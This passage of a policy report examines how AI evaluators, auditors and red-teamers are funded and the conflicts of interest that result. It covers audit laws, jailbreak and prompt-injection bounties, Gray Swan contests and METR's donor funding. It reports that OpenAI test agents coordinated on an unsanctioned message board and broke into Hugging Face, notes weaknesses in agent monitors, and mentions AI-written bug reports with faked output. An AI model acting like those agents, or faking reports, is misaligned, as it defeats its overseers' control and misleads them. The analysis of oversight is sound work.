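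The pay rule resembles California's ban on per-ticket pay for camera vendors, and it may lead to similar disputes. A contract that promised renewal after a clean report would probably break the rule, because future payments would depend on the result. The rule can't cover an evaluator's private guess that a clean report will please the client, because that guess involves no contract term.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may assess whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. A legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* describes stricter conflict rules than SB 813's. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. They must also decline an audit if they have a financial, business or employment relationship that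 could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

That wording could cover Desai's firm, which designs controls and then audits them. It presumably does not cover the audit fee, since SB 813 expressly allows one. Regulators may still have to decide how large a share of an auditor's income a fee can be before it impairs objectivity. The bill also protects auditors' employees who report wrongdoing, which gives the state some chance of learning about pressure that isn't written into a contract.

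OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it did not want California to have its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing.

Under all of these arrangements, the developer usually chooses and pays its auditor. The arrangements differ in why the developer would hire an auditor and how freely it can choose one.

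| Arrangement | Reason to hire an auditor | Who is eligible |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Any auditor the company considers independent |
| Illinois SB 315 | Legal duty, every year | An independent third party |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Legal duty for the largest developers | A licensed IVO |
| Connecticut pilot | Help in court | One of up to five approved IVOs |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No duty, but a court may consider the audit | Registered auditors from 2029 |

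### Critics and defenders of developer-paid audits

AI Frontiers argues that a verifier's wish to win customers may conflict with high safety standards, and proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. Supporters of independent verification organizations expect competition to improve standards and keep them up to date. They include the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls the idea "regulatory markets", and the policy analyst Dean Ball.

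The effect of competition among evaluators depends on what developers want to buy. A developer that hopes to find flaws before criminals do will look for the most skilled evaluator, so competition will reward skill. If the developer only needs a certificate for a court case, or an auditor's name by 31 December, it has reason to choose the cheapest and least demanding evaluator that qualifies. Licensing can set a minimum standard but gives developers little reason to pay for more.

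Defenders also argue that evaluators have reputations to protect. The Transparency Coalition notes that Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books, collapsed after the fraud came out. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, instead takes Enron as evidence that "financial dependence undermines oversight". Both readings fit the facts, since Andersen collapsed, but the risk of collapse had not been enough to make it refuse its approval.

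Reputation can discipline an evaluator only if someone discovers its mistake and blames the evaluator. A missed jailbreak may well be discovered after the model's release, but a weakness in the developer's internal security may stay hidden until a thief uses it. Even when a missed flaw is discovered, the evaluator can say that it had too little time or access, and it will often be right. For anyone to judge the evaluator's work fairly, reports would therefore have to state what it was not allowed to test, as Desai recommends.

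The need for expertise is a better reason to use private evaluators than to let developers choose them. Supporters of IVOs say that private verifiers understand the technology better than government agencies do, and the Frontier Model Forum also values outside assessors' expertise. But someone other than the developer could hire the same experts. The audit firms in the Gujarat experiment were also private, and many of their reports became more accurate once factories no longer chose their auditors. Developers do know useful things about which evaluator suits a particular system. Random assignment could send a computer security specialist to test for biological risks, unless the administrator first sorted evaluators by skill.

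Speed is a clearer argument for having developers pay. A developer can sign a contract within weeks, while California has until 2028 just to publish its criteria for IVOs. Supporters of private verification also argue that legislators cannot write detailed safety rules fast enough to keep up with the technology. An evaluator hired by the developer can start now, even if a more independent arrangement would be better later.

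Critics of developer funding have the most difficulty saying where else the money would come from. Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for the amount of evaluation needed, and the funding map shows few funders. Refusing developers' money without replacing it could mean fewer outside evaluations, when developers already run about two-thirds of published evaluations themselves. Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would let them supply the money without choosing who receives it.

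## AI red-teamers paid for each flaw they find

A developer can also run a bounty programme, which pays outside red-teamers a reward only when they defeat a model's safeguards. In the formula F + bN, F is zero and b is the reward, as with a camera vendor that earns a fixed sum per ticket. But a city usually gains money when its vendor reports a violation, while a developer that accepts a finding has to pay for it and then fix its own product.

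### From report to reward

The developer first decides which flaws it will pay for. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or other material to hijack an AI agent that reads it. The bounty does not cover jailbreaks, but researchers can apply to separate private programmes for those that involve particular dangers, such as biological weapons.

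A red-teamer submits a report with enough detail for the developer to repeat the result. Under its security bounty rules, Anthropic pays nothing for a report that lacks this detail. OpenAI pays for a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time.

The developer's staff check each report, grade its severity and set the payment. According to *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the public safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for a severe problem if the researcher can reproduce it consistently and suggests a fix. OpenAI pays more for ordinary security flaws in its software. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports a base reward of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones.

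The highest rewards for defeating a model's safeguards are for universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions or topics. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten biology and chemistry test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but reduced the test to five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and raised the reward to $50,000.

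Anthropic has run similar programmes by invitation. It once offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and later raised the maximum to $25,000, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Both programmes tested safeguards before their public release, so that Anthropic could fix any flaws first.

Researchers in OpenAI's private programme sign a non-disclosure agreement. This keeps working jailbreaks away from people who might misuse them, but also gives OpenAI considerable control over what the public learns.

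### Gray Swan's prize contests

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs public contests in which people compete to break AI models in simulated settings. It held one in March and April 2025 with the UK government's AI Security Institute and co-sponsors including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later contest, which focused on prompt injections that the agent's user would not notice.

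| | Spring 2025 contest | Later prompt-injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Accepted findings | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per accepted finding | About $2.77 | About $4.63 |

These findings were cheap partly because most participants earned nothing. Gray Swan paid only 161 people in the 2025 contest, about $1,070 each on average. The prize money also excludes the cost of running the models and organising the contest. A $50,000 universal jailbreak isn't directly comparable, because it has to defeat a released model's safeguards on every test question.

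Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan's largest contest so far began in October 2026, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Reflection's model, Beam, among the participants, so Reflection was helping to pay for attacks on its own product.

Gray Swan, the organiser, has its own conflict of interest. Its *Latest News* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its security platform, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses attacks from the contests to test and publicly compare developers' models. Red-teamers who win prizes have little reason to protect a developer, but Gray Swan might have one because it sells to the same developers.

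### Why curl stopped paying

The best-documented flood of weak reports hit an ordinary software project, curl, a free program for transferring data that has up to 30 billion installations. Its maintainers used to pay from $500 for a minor security flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. In 2025, AI-written reports began to overwhelm them. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one report of a flaw in a function that did not exist, which included faked output from a debugging tool.

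Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimated that one report in six used to reveal a real security flaw, but that the rate had fallen to one in 20 or 30. If each report takes an hour to check, finding one real flaw goes from taking 6 hours to taking 20 or 30.

If one report in 30 earns the minimum $500, the average report is worth about $17 to its sender. A report written entirely by a chatbot was probably worth much less, but it cost almost nothing to produce. Refusing to pay for bad reports therefore does not stop people from sending them.

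Stenberg asked people whether they had used AI, but after a few reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. He also shamed them publicly, which helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

The junk reports did disappear, but probably not only because curl stopped paying bounties. On 4 February Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty might not make much difference. He reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and that 15 to 16 per cent of them revealed real vulnerabilities. Almost every report now involved AI, but most were very good. People on other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, which suggests that better AI tools explain much of the improvement.

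Projects that pay no bounty can also be flooded with reports. After Stenberg's talk on the subject in February, an audience member described a 600 per cent rise in reports to a project that had never paid for them. The curl case shows that pay per finding becomes hard to administer when reports are easy to write and slow to check, but it doesn't show how much of the flood the payments caused.

One of Brockmeier's readers suggested charging $10 to submit a report. With a $500 reward, a report would then be worth submitting only if its chance of acceptance were more than one in 50. Becker and Stigler's private enforcers would have faced a similar deterrent, because they had to pay the defendant's costs when a case failed. But a fee could put off a student with a genuine finding. Stenberg said that every way of limiting reports makes it harder to submit good ones too.

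AI contests have mostly solved the problem by automating the checks. In the later Gray Swan contest, participants saw the model's response before deciding whether to submit it, yet the judges still rejected 87 per cent of the 67,634 submissions. Judging them all by hand, at five minutes each, would have taken one person nearly three years of full-time work. Software usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a second automated judge scored its reply to the user.

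The number of accepted findings depends on how strict the judging software is. Dziemian and colleagues required a score above 7 out of 10, a threshold they based on earlier contests but did not test on this one. After the 2025 contest, the organisers used a stricter judge to choose attacks for a permanent test of AI models. Some of the 62,000 accepted findings may therefore have been marginal.

### Copies and exaggeration

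A red-teamer who is paid for each finding can earn more by reusing one successful attack than by looking for a new weakness. In the 2025 contest, many successful attacks needed only small changes to work on other tasks and models, so the 62,000 findings represent far fewer distinct flaws. Dziemian and colleagues excluded duplicate attacks on the same model and task from their figures, but they counted an attack that differed by one character as new.

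A duplicate finding can be useful if it shows that several models share a weakness. It is less useful when two people report the same bug in the same program. Stenberg sees more of these detailed duplicates now that reporters use AI, presumably because similar tools find similar bugs.

Reporters also exaggerate how serious a flaw is. Stenberg said of curl's $10,000 top reward, "that's why every report is labeled critical". The simplest remedy is to ignore the reporter's own grade. Contests can also define the harmful actions in advance, which leaves reporters much less room to exaggerate. But if every listed action earns the same reward, red-teamers will concentrate on the easy ones.

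OpenAI uses a different remedy for security flaws, paying a bonus for high-quality reports. It says that a reliable demonstration helps its engineers see when an attacker could exploit the flaw and what damage it would do. Such a demonstration makes it harder to pass off a minor flaw as critical.

### Slow searches and rising prices

A flat price per finding encourages red-teamers to look for flaws that are quick to find. In the later contest, 0.5 per cent of attempts succeeded against the strongest model and 8.5 per cent against the weakest. At the same price per success, an attempt on the weakest model would have earned 17 times as much on average. Gray Swan hid the models' names to discourage participants from favouring particular models, and most models attracted between 130 and 160 participants. This is some evidence that participants did not neglect the strong models, although it does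 not show how hard each person tried.

The rules can exclude flaws that take a long time to exploit or work only some of the time. That contest gave the agent only one turn to respond, so nobody could win by misleading it over a longer conversation. OpenAI's 50 per cent rule excludes an attack that works one time in ten, though a criminal who tried it on 1,000 people could expect 100 successes. Both rules make judging easier, but their downside is hard to measure because no one knows which flaws the red-teamers would otherwise have found.

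Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. Attacking agents requires more technical skill than attacking the chatbots of 2024, when the best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. If each flaw takes longer to find and the payment for it stays the same, skilled people will earn less per hour and may leave for salaried work. Gray Swan has responded with challenges for beginners, training certificates and larger prizes.

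Rising rewards could also tempt red-teamers to hold back what they have found. OpenAI doubled its $25,000 reward for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 less than three months after announcing it. Someone who found one in June could have claimed $50,000 by waiting until the July announcement. But in the meantime, OpenAI might have fixed the flaw or another researcher might have reported it first. Even if the finder knew the reward would double, waiting would pay only if the flaw had a better than even chance of still qualifying.

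OpenAI has also raised its security rewards. *Security on the path to AGI* announced an increase in the top payout from $20,000 to $100,000. In November 2026 the company more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. This time it applied the new ranges to unpaid reports and topped up rewards from the previous 30 days. Researchers therefore have little reason to delay reporting a flaw if they expect a rise within a month, though they still have a reason if they expect one in six months.

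Rising rewards give red-teamers a motive to delay reporting flaws, but they are not evidence that anyone has done so. Such delays would be hard to detect, because a researcher who waited for a higher reward would look much like one who had just found the flaw.

### When the developer judges its own flaws

A developer that judges the findings it pays for can save money by rejecting valid ones. OpenAI's own teams assess reports to its public safety bounty, and the company has discretion over whether to pay for a partial success in the private programme. A developer could call a finding a duplicate or lower its severity, and the researcher would struggle to prove otherwise without seeing the other reports. A non-disclosure agreement also makes it harder to ask an outsider for a second opinion.

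This danger follows from the rules, not from a documented case of OpenAI or Anthropic cheating a red-teamer. A developer that wants to hear about its flaws also has good reason to be fair. If researchers expect it to reject half their valid findings, a $50,000 reward is worth only $25,000 to them. The best researchers may then stop looking or sell their findings to someone else.

The 2025 contest gave participants more protection by letting them appeal the software's initial decision to experts from the UK AI Security Institute, who did not work for the companies that built the models. Developers could offer the same right of appeal in their private programmes if the outside judge also signed a non-disclosure agreement. They could also publish how many reports they received, accepted and rejected as duplicates, without revealing how any attack worked.

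### Paying for the first, the best or every finding

A prize for the first success encourages speed. Red-teamers have less reason to hoard flaws, and the developer doesn't have to pay for duplicates. But if ten equally good teams compete for $25,000, each wins $2,500 on average, so a team that needs weeks of preparation may not enter. Once someone wins, the others have little reason to look for a second flaw, which the developer would also have to fix. Landes and Posner's objection to competing enforcers also applies here, because the losing teams' work may largely duplicate the winner's.

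A prize for the best work suits flaws that are hard to count. OpenAI held a contest with a $500,000 prize pool to find weaknesses in GPT-OSS-20B, a model anyone can download. More than 600 teams took part, and a panel chose ten winners, according to Holistic AI, whose team was one of them. A team could improve its chances by studying one subtle flaw thoroughly, and would gain little from submitting 100 easy ones. But expert judges have to read long submissions and decide whether an unusual flaw is worth more than a common one. They can disagree, and teams may find their decisions hard to predict.

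Paying for every accepted finding produces the most findings and gives latecomers a reason to continue. It is also the arrangement most vulnerable to copied findings and floods of submissions. A developer can reduce copying by paying only for new flaws, as Anthropic did in its earlier programme, but it then has to decide when two attacks count as the same.

The 2025 contest mixed these approaches. It gave prizes for being first to break a particular model on a particular task, for finding many breaks, for speed and for overall performance. It also rewarded people who caught a model refusing a harmless request. A developer that pays only for jailbreaks could fix them by making its model refuse more. This prize gave developers evidence of when their models already refused too much.

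None of the three pays for a careful search that finds nothing, so a red-teamer who spends a month failing to break a strong model earns the same as one who never tried.

### Three conditions for paying by the finding

Bounties work best when the client can easily repeat a finding. A developer can run the same attack on the same model many times, and may need to because the model's responses can vary. In ten trials, an attack with a true success rate of 40 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of reaching OpenAI's 50 per cent threshold. In 100 trials, it would rarely do so. A city can't repeat a red-light violation, so it can only re-examine the photographs and signal records, which a badly placed sensor or a wrong clock will also have affected.

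A wrong report also probably harms nobody outside the programme. If a red-teamer submits a false jailbreak, the developer spends some time checking it and rejects it. But when the police approve a false traffic ticket, a driver who never agreed to take part has to pay it or spend time contesting it. AI bounties would lose this advantage if regulators fined developers based on unchecked reports, or if red-teamers published those reports.

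An absence of reports does not prove that an AI system is safe. This problem arises less often with traffic tickets, since a driver without tickets does not receive a safety certificate, though a city may wrongly conclude that an intersection is safe because its camera issues few tickets. An AI developer has more to gain from such a conclusion. It could announce that no one had claimed its $50,000 reward, when the reason was that the reward was too low or few people had been allowed to try.

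If each red-teamer has an independent 1 per cent chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent with ten red-teamers and 63 per cent with 100. The public can't interpret an unclaimed reward without knowing how many people tried and for how long.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's AI standards centre, reports that participants in the later contest successfully attacked all 13 models at least once. Dziemian and colleagues caution that the participants knew more about each agent's task than a real attacker usually would. The contest's success rates can help customers compare models, but they do not measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

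## AI evaluators funded by donors and governments

An evaluator funded by donations or taxes doesn't need a fee or a bounty from the developer. In the formula F + bN, donors or governments pay F, so the developer cannot raise or lower it. But the evaluator still needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and it has to keep its funders' support.

### METR's donors

METR, the best-known evaluator of this kind, takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. It lists foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which it advises on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

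METR's funding has grown quickly. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED, raised about $17 million for it in 2024, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million in six months, though donors may pay that money over several years.

According to METR's *Why donate?*, METR cannot accept gifts made "by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". It was previously open to gifts from developers' staff if the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Former employees who still own shares in a developer can presumably still give.

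Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, does accept donations from AI companies' employees. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and Transluce had not carried out any paid evaluations.

Anthropic cannot cancel its employees' gifts the way it could cancel a contract. But the donors probably hold most of their wealth in Anthropic shares, so a report that badly hurt the company could also make the people who provide almost a third of Transluce's revenue less wealthy. Transluce promises to publish these percentages every year, which lets readers take the conflict of interest into account but does not remove it.

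### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They also found that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

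*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid METR nothing but gave the investigators free use of its models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. Providing that access probably cost OpenAI less.

Stan (2026) points out in a press account of the investigation, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, that the investigators used a model from the same family that took part in the attack. They did most of their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 122 of the transcripts they studied came from agents that ran on the same model and had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues warn that the AI analysts' work was hard to check and that they had much worse judgement than human researchers.

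METR could have afforded the $400,000, which is less than 0.6 per cent of the money it raised in those six months, but it could not have bought the other things OpenAI provided. OpenAI supplied transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning, let the investigators use GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that block cybersecurity work, and let them process ten times as much text per minute as the original limit allowed.

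OpenAI had a large say in what the investigators could examine and publish. It set the period the investigation covered, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a broad description of the terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100.

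The original plan allowed two days on site, and the investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI then invited them back twice, and they ended up with six days and about 1,300 transcripts. The extra access changed what they found. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the others' work.

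OpenAI didn't have to be this generous. If it had stopped after two days, METR's report would have been less accurate, even with the same donors and conflict policy.

METR did secure one useful protection. The report opens with a statement on whether OpenAI removed anything important that the two sides could not agree on how to describe. OpenAI had not, but if a developer did insist on hiding an important finding, readers would at least learn that something was missing.

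A more mundane drawback of free model use is that nobody has to check the bill. In March 2026 a thief stole a METR access key and used about $600,000 of free credits over three weeks before METR noticed. METR (2026) explains that the key had no spending limit, partly because METR was not paying, and that its staff were used to running very large tests. METR must normally use a great deal of free computing to have overlooked an extra $200,000 or so a week.

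### When access works like a fee

A developer can penalise a donor-funded evaluator by ending its access. In an invented example, an evaluator raises $10 million a year, and its donors would give 20 per cent less if it could no longer examine a leading developer's unreleased models. If a harsh finding raises the chance of losing access by 10 percentage points, the finding costs the evaluator $200,000 on average. So b is minus $200,000, although the developer has never paid the evaluator anything.

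Donors could also push b the other way. If the same finding attracted $300,000 in new gifts, the evaluator would gain $100,000 by publishing it.

Even an evaluator that does not care about money has a reason to protect its access. It may believe, perhaps correctly, that softening one report will let it catch something worse next year. That argument could sway someone who would refuse a bribe.

Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. Most evaluators never admit to making such judgement calls. Wijk and colleagues stand by their main conclusions, though readers can't tell which judgement calls they mean.

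METR has continued to publish unwelcome findings. In 2026 its staff tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, and reported new weaknesses in both. These reports are good evidence that METR does not simply protect its access, but weaker evidence that it never softens a report, because the public doesn't see the earlier drafts.

Anthropic has since developed a closer relationship with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members work on company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

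Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement better than an evaluator that charges fees. The operational requirement is harder to meet for people who need Anthropic's computers and building passes to do their work.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank supervisor has the government's backing. Gyges is right about the legal position, but expelling METR would embarrass Anthropic because it made its commitment in public. Anthropic could more easily answer METR's requests slowly or restrict one important dataset, and outsiders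 might never hear about it.

Controlling access to models can give a developer more power over an evaluator than paying the evaluator a fee does. An evaluator that loses a paying client can look for another, but only Anthropic can provide access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and tests models, is funded by donations and paid work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $47.8 million in donations since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. That is roughly 96 per cent of the value of all donations with listed amounts. The true share is somewhat lower, because the list omits gifts below $70,000 and the amount of one foundation's grant.

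One grant in October 2026 accounts for $22.7 million. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding Epoch, Epoch would have to replace almost all its donated income, so it has a strong reason to keep that donor satisfied. This does not mean that Coefficient Giving has tried to influence Epoch's findings.

Epoch has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and uses any profit mainly to subsidise its public research. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so it has a financial interest in the industry's success whoever its clients are.

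OpenAI paid Epoch to develop FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch did not mention OpenAI's role when it introduced the benchmark in November 2024. It disclosed the funding in December, around the time OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems were surprised to learn that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

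Epoch acknowledged in January 2025 that it should have been more open about its partnership with OpenAI, which their agreement had prevented it from disclosing until around o3's launch. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on them, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set of problems OpenAI had not seen.

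The dispute did not show that OpenAI had cheated or that the score was wrong. But people who read about o3's score before the disclosure could not take into account that OpenAI had paid for the test and seen most of the answers. The unseen problems serve as a back-check. If a model does much better on problems its developer has seen than on equally difficult ones the developer has not seen, its score on the seen problems is suspect.

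Epoch AI now names OpenAI as a partner in developing FrontierMath and commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. Some later funding for the benchmark was philanthropic, including $70,000 from Coefficient Giving for improvements in March 2025. Epoch still works with OpenAI on the benchmark, and in 2026 the two collaborated on an audit of its data. Epoch's page does not say how much any developer paid, so readers cannot judge the size of the conflict of interest it discloses.

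### Government institutes

Governments can pay evaluators out of taxes, so the evaluators need neither clients nor donors. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute in 2023. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute, now called CAISI. Two years later, METR raised about seven times that amount in six months.

Neither institute began with a legal power to demand access to a model. Tech Policy Press reports that CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers. A developer that disliked its findings could therefore share less next time, which is much the same problem METR has.

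A government can solve this problem by passing a law. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to general-purpose AI models and fine a developer that refuses. An evaluator working for the Commission would not have to worry about whether the developer would invite it back. METR's contract with the European AI Office doesn't give METR that power elsewhere.

Pay is another difficulty. Government salaries are usually far below what AI developers offer, and even METR, which can set its own salaries, struggles to compete for researchers. An institute could therefore have the right to inspect a model but lack people who know how to test it.

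Elections can also change what a public evaluator does. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names. The Trump administration also reorganised the American institute, which industry sources described as "sidelined", according to Tech Policy Press.

In an August 2026 letter, senators criticised the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to AI models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). One of their examples was an order that the Commerce Department issued to Anthropic in June under a rarely used power. CAISI is part of the same department, so a developer might hesitate to tell it about a weakness voluntarily if another official there could use the information against the company.

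A publicly funded evaluator may not be neutral either. In Florida, government engineers shortened yellow lights while the state took a share of the camera fines. Similarly, a government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome a finding that would delay a release. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House still preferred the industry to police itself. CAISI's staff could hardly count on political support for a report that called for anything stricter.

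### Developers that nobody examines

A donor-funded evaluator can choose which models to test, but developers can choose whether to help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the companies' involvement.

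None of the 15 covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI. Google and Meta took part in a separate METR pilot, which assessed the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. But the companies that cooperated most have received the most detailed public scrutiny, so a developer can avoid criticism by not taking part, much as a factory in Gujarat could by not filing an audit.

METR's tests of the Chinese models show that an evaluator can do some work without the developer's permission. But it has to wait until the model is released, and it cannot examine training, security or how the developer uses the model internally.

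More money would not immediately fill these gaps. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, not counting its leadership. To place six people at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, METR would need 36, which is more than it has, and nobody would be left to do research or test other models.

Donors may also be less willing to pay for repetitive work. In its funding announcement, METR promised "ambitious projects", such as studying how AI could speed up AI development. But AI models also need the same dull checks every time they change, much like Sacramento's quarterly camera inspections, and donors who prefer new research have no duty to keep funding them.

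### Ties to effective altruism

Much of the philanthropic money for AI evaluation comes from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations that calls for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He argues that most of them belong to a network built on the movement's money, in which the same people keep appearing. For example, a METR board member used to be a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of Guidelight, another member organisation, previously worked for both OpenAI and a philanthropic fund.

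Others object to personal ties with developers. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would generally have to decline the audit.

One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. If the appointment was not already under discussion during the investigation, there was no conflict of interest at the time, but there would be one in a future investigation.

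AI companies and safety officials also reply that the field has always been small, and that former employees of leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is a fair defence of hiring them, but not of letting them judge a spouse's or former colleague's work, since an evaluation organisation can assign someone else. Small ones will find that harder, which is another reason for the field to grow.

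A shared outlook is harder to deal with than a personal tie because it can affect everyone in the organisation. If donors and staff all expect AI to become uncontrollable, they may look hardest for signs of that and miss more ordinary harms, such as fraud or discrimination. They may also read ambiguous evidence as alarming and report a danger that isn't there.

METR's findings have not always been alarming. In a randomised trial, it found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, which counted against the expectation that AI would quickly speed up software development. One such result can't rule out a general bias, but a group that only wanted to raise the alarm would have had little reason to publicise it.

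Critics sometimes accuse the same evaluators of being too friendly to developers and too frightened of their products. Both criticisms could be true if Leicht is right that developers benefit from somewhat scary findings. Testing for either bias would require evaluators with different funders and views to examine the same model under the same conditions, as economists did when they compared credit ratings paid for by issuers with those paid for by investors.

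Some candidates have fewer ties to the effective altruism movement. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a large consulting firm, and the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. But these firms earn their income by selling services to companies, so hiring them would bring back the commercial pressure that donations were meant to avoid.

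## Pooled funds, insurers and pay for accuracy

A pooled fund would take developers' money without letting them choose who receives it. Compulsory insurance would let developers choose the firm that judges their safety, but that firm would lose money if it was wrong. An evaluator's pay could also depend on how accurate its work proves to be.

### How a compulsory fund would work

The most detailed design for an AI fund comes from Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Under their plan, developers and eventually companies that use AI would pay for evaluations by IVOs, the licensed private verifiers. The process would go roughly as follows:

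1. A law makes companies pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee follows a sliding scale and depends on how much work their systems require.
2. A separate administrator collects the money. Neither the companies nor the IVOs help govern it, and a publicly accountable body approves its budget and fees.
3. IVOs bid for a job by submitting a plan of what they will test, how, and what access they need. A committee rejects inadequate plans before it compares prices.
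4. The company may object that the chosen IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it may not choose a different one.
5. The administrator pays as the IVO reaches milestones, such as finishing data collection, handing over evidence that others can inspect, and submitting the final assessment.

An IVO would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, so b in the formula F + bN would be zero. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could less easily favour IVOs whose conclusions it liked.

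A fixed fee still rewards an IVO for doing less work. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the body that licenses IVOs to review a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and any that draw credible complaints. The licensing body could make an IVO redo unsupported work at its own expense, or suspend it from new jobs. Good reviews would help an IVO win later assignments, so repeat business would depend on the quality of its work rather than on pleasing the developer.

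The administrator would divide the money into five accounts:

- Core verification covers the ordinary evaluations.
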